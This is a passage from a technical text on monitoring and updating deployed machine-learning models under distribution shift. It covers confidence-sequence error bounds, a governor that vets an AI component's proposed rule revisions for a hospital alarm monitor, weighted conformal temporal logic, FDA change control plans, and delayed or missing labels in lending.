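1. Compare recent inputs and the model's confidence with a reference period, and estimate what kind of drift is most likely.
2. Pick a random sample of cases from the recent window and obtain their correct labels.
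3. Compute an upper bound on the model's error rate in the window, using a confidence sequence.
4. If the bound is below a chosen limit, continue, perhaps with a small correction. If it is above the limit, stop making automatic decisions, hand cases to people, and consider retraining or returning to an earlier version.

The number of labels can decide whether the system keeps running. Suppose the limit is 10%, and at the tenth check the system is wrong on 3% of the labelled cases. With 400 labels, Hoeffding's inequality with the error δ₁₀ from the table gives an upper bound of 13.1%, so the system hands over to people. With 1,600 labels the bound is 8.0%, and the system keeps running.

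The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, the system never continues normally while the error rate in the window is above the limit. Lamaakal and colleagues report almost no violations, with moderate overhead, on two image collections and a synthetic stream. The theorem requires labels for a uniformly random sample of the window, and these are easier to get for images that an expert can label on request than for loans.

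Many systems use thresholds without such a guarantee. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) tested rules of this kind on 1.35 million loans. Each year, the rules compared measures of drift and accuracy with fixed thresholds, which determined whether to retrain the model, adjust only its predicted probabilities, or do nothing. The best compromise reduced the cost of retraining by about 73% compared with retraining every year, and made the model modestly worse at ranking borrowers by risk. But Rahman and Tabassum chose the thresholds using the same nine years, 2010 to 2018, on which they evaluated the rules. The result shows that a good rule existed for those years, but it is weaker evidence that anyone could have picked it in 2010.

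### Revising the specification

Sometimes the specification itself becomes outdated. Lanotte's example is a hospital monitor. When a patient's blood oxygen drops, an alarm sounds, and the staff must record an intervention between 1 and 3 time units later with probability at least 90%. A change in staffing may make this rule fail constantly. The monitor's output doesn't show whether the rule no longer fits the ward or care has become worse.

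An AI component could propose a new rule, but the easiest way to remove violations is to weaken the requirement. In Lanotte's design, a separate program called the governor therefore decides:

1. When a detector reports drift, the AI component proposes revisions.
2. The governor discards any revision that changes protected parts of the rule or goes beyond a range of time limits and probabilities set by the designer.
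3. It selects one remaining candidate and assigns it a share of a lifetime error budget, for example by halving the share at each new version.
4. It tests the candidate only on alarms that occur after the selection, while the current rule stays in force.
5. It activates the candidate once the lower confidence bounds are high enough for all alarms together *and* for the protected alarms alone.

The separate check on protected alarms was necessary in a simulation with 30,000 alarms. The AI component, a small regression model, proposed extending the time limit from 3 units to 8. Staff met the longer limit for 95.3% of all alarms but only 60.8% of the critical ones, which made up a tenth of the total. A check on the overall rate would have activated the rule after 3,321 alarms, but the governor never activated it. The model optimised the overall rate and was not given the rate for critical alarms.

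Protecting a rare group takes a long time. With a 90% requirement and a typical error share, the governor needs 928 protected alarms, even if staff respond correctly to every one. If 1% of alarms are protected, it must wait for about 92,800 alarms in total. The design also permits only one candidate per active rule, so a candidate that never passes can block all later ones.

The rule in force when an alarm sounds still applies to that alarm after the rule is revised. Otherwise, a revision could turn an earlier failure into a success. For example, an intervention after 6 time units violates the original rule but satisfies the proposed one.

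Lanotte states that the certificate covers the alarms used in the test, not later ones. Two wards could produce identical records up to the day of activation and behave differently afterwards. Extending the guarantee to future alarms requires assuming that conditions stay stable, which the test data cannot establish.

### Temporal rules under a known kind of shift

Lanotte's rules are either satisfied or violated, while *signal temporal logic* also measures by how much. If a rule requires a vehicle's speed to stay below 30 for the next three seconds, and the speeds are 24, 27 and 29, the rule holds with a margin of 1. The sign of the margin can classify a recorded path as normal or abnormal. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) learns rules for this purpose from labelled examples.

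Conformal prediction is used to quantify how reliable the classifications are. Since the examples come from training conditions, each one is weighted by how common its conditions are in use divided by how common they are in training. If 10% of the training paths and 40% of the paths in use are in rain, each rainy example gets a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4 and each dry one a weight of 0.6/0.9 = 0.67.

With exact weights, weighted averages over the training examples equal averages under the new conditions, provided that the correct label for a given path has not changed and that training included every kind of path that occurs in use. The exact weights are unknown in practice, so Wang and colleagues estimate them from the distances between similar paths and cut off extreme values. Their experiments support this method, but the guarantee holds only for exact weights.

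### A regulator's specification of permitted change

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, lets manufacturers agree future changes in advance. If the agency authorises a *predetermined change control plan* together with a device, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without a new application for each. Congress gave these plans a basis in law at the end of 2022. The FDA published final guidance on plans for AI software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. It asks for three parts:

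- a description of the planned modifications
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, with criteria that each one must meet
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The plan is in effect a specification for updating the model from one version to the next. A similar plan for the lender might allow monthly retraining on the same attributes, require a demographic parity ratio of at least 0.8 and a failure rate below 1% on fresh samples, and keep the old model if an update misses either threshold. Adding an attribute would fall outside the plan and need a new review.

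Fixing the criteria in advance also prevents a manufacturer from choosing a test after seeing the results. But the three parts don't prove that every permitted update is safe. A manufacturer could test each update at 95% confidence and still accept a bad one eventually, unless the protocol also limits the total probability of error across all updates.

### Late labels and feedback

Measuring a model's accuracy requires correct labels, which often arrive late. Leest and colleagues note that a lender may learn of a default only months after approving the loan, and that fraud may be discovered only through an investigation or a customer's complaint. If outcomes take a year and the lender retrains monthly, it will have deployed twelve more versions before it can measure the first one's errors. Engineers therefore watch for changes in the inputs, although the size of such a change is a poor predictor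 of its effect. A failed join that empties a whole group of columns may barely affect accuracy, while a short delay in updating one other column may seriously reduce it.

Some labels never arrive. The lender doesn't find out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can't draw the uniformly random sample of labelled cases that Drift2Act needs. A confidence sequence for defaults among approved applicants contains no information about wrong refusals. The lender could approve a small random share of the applicants that the model refuses and observe whether they repay, but this costs money and the outcomes still arrive late.

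A deployed model can change the data it later learns from. For example, a lender's next training set will contain repayment records only for people whom the current model approved. If that model wrongly refuses everyone in some occupation, the new data will contain no evidence of the mistake.

Applicants may also react to the model. At a cut-off of 53,000, the toy lender just passes, with a ratio of 0.802. Suppose the cut-off becomes known, and advantaged applicants who earn up to 3,000 too little find ways to declare the missing amount. The lender then approves 70% of advantaged applicants instead of 67%, and the ratio falls to 0.77. D has changed because of M, so no certificate from earlier applications could have covered the change. The lender could measure it in a trial with real applicants, but only if the trial lasted long enough for people to learn the rule and respond.
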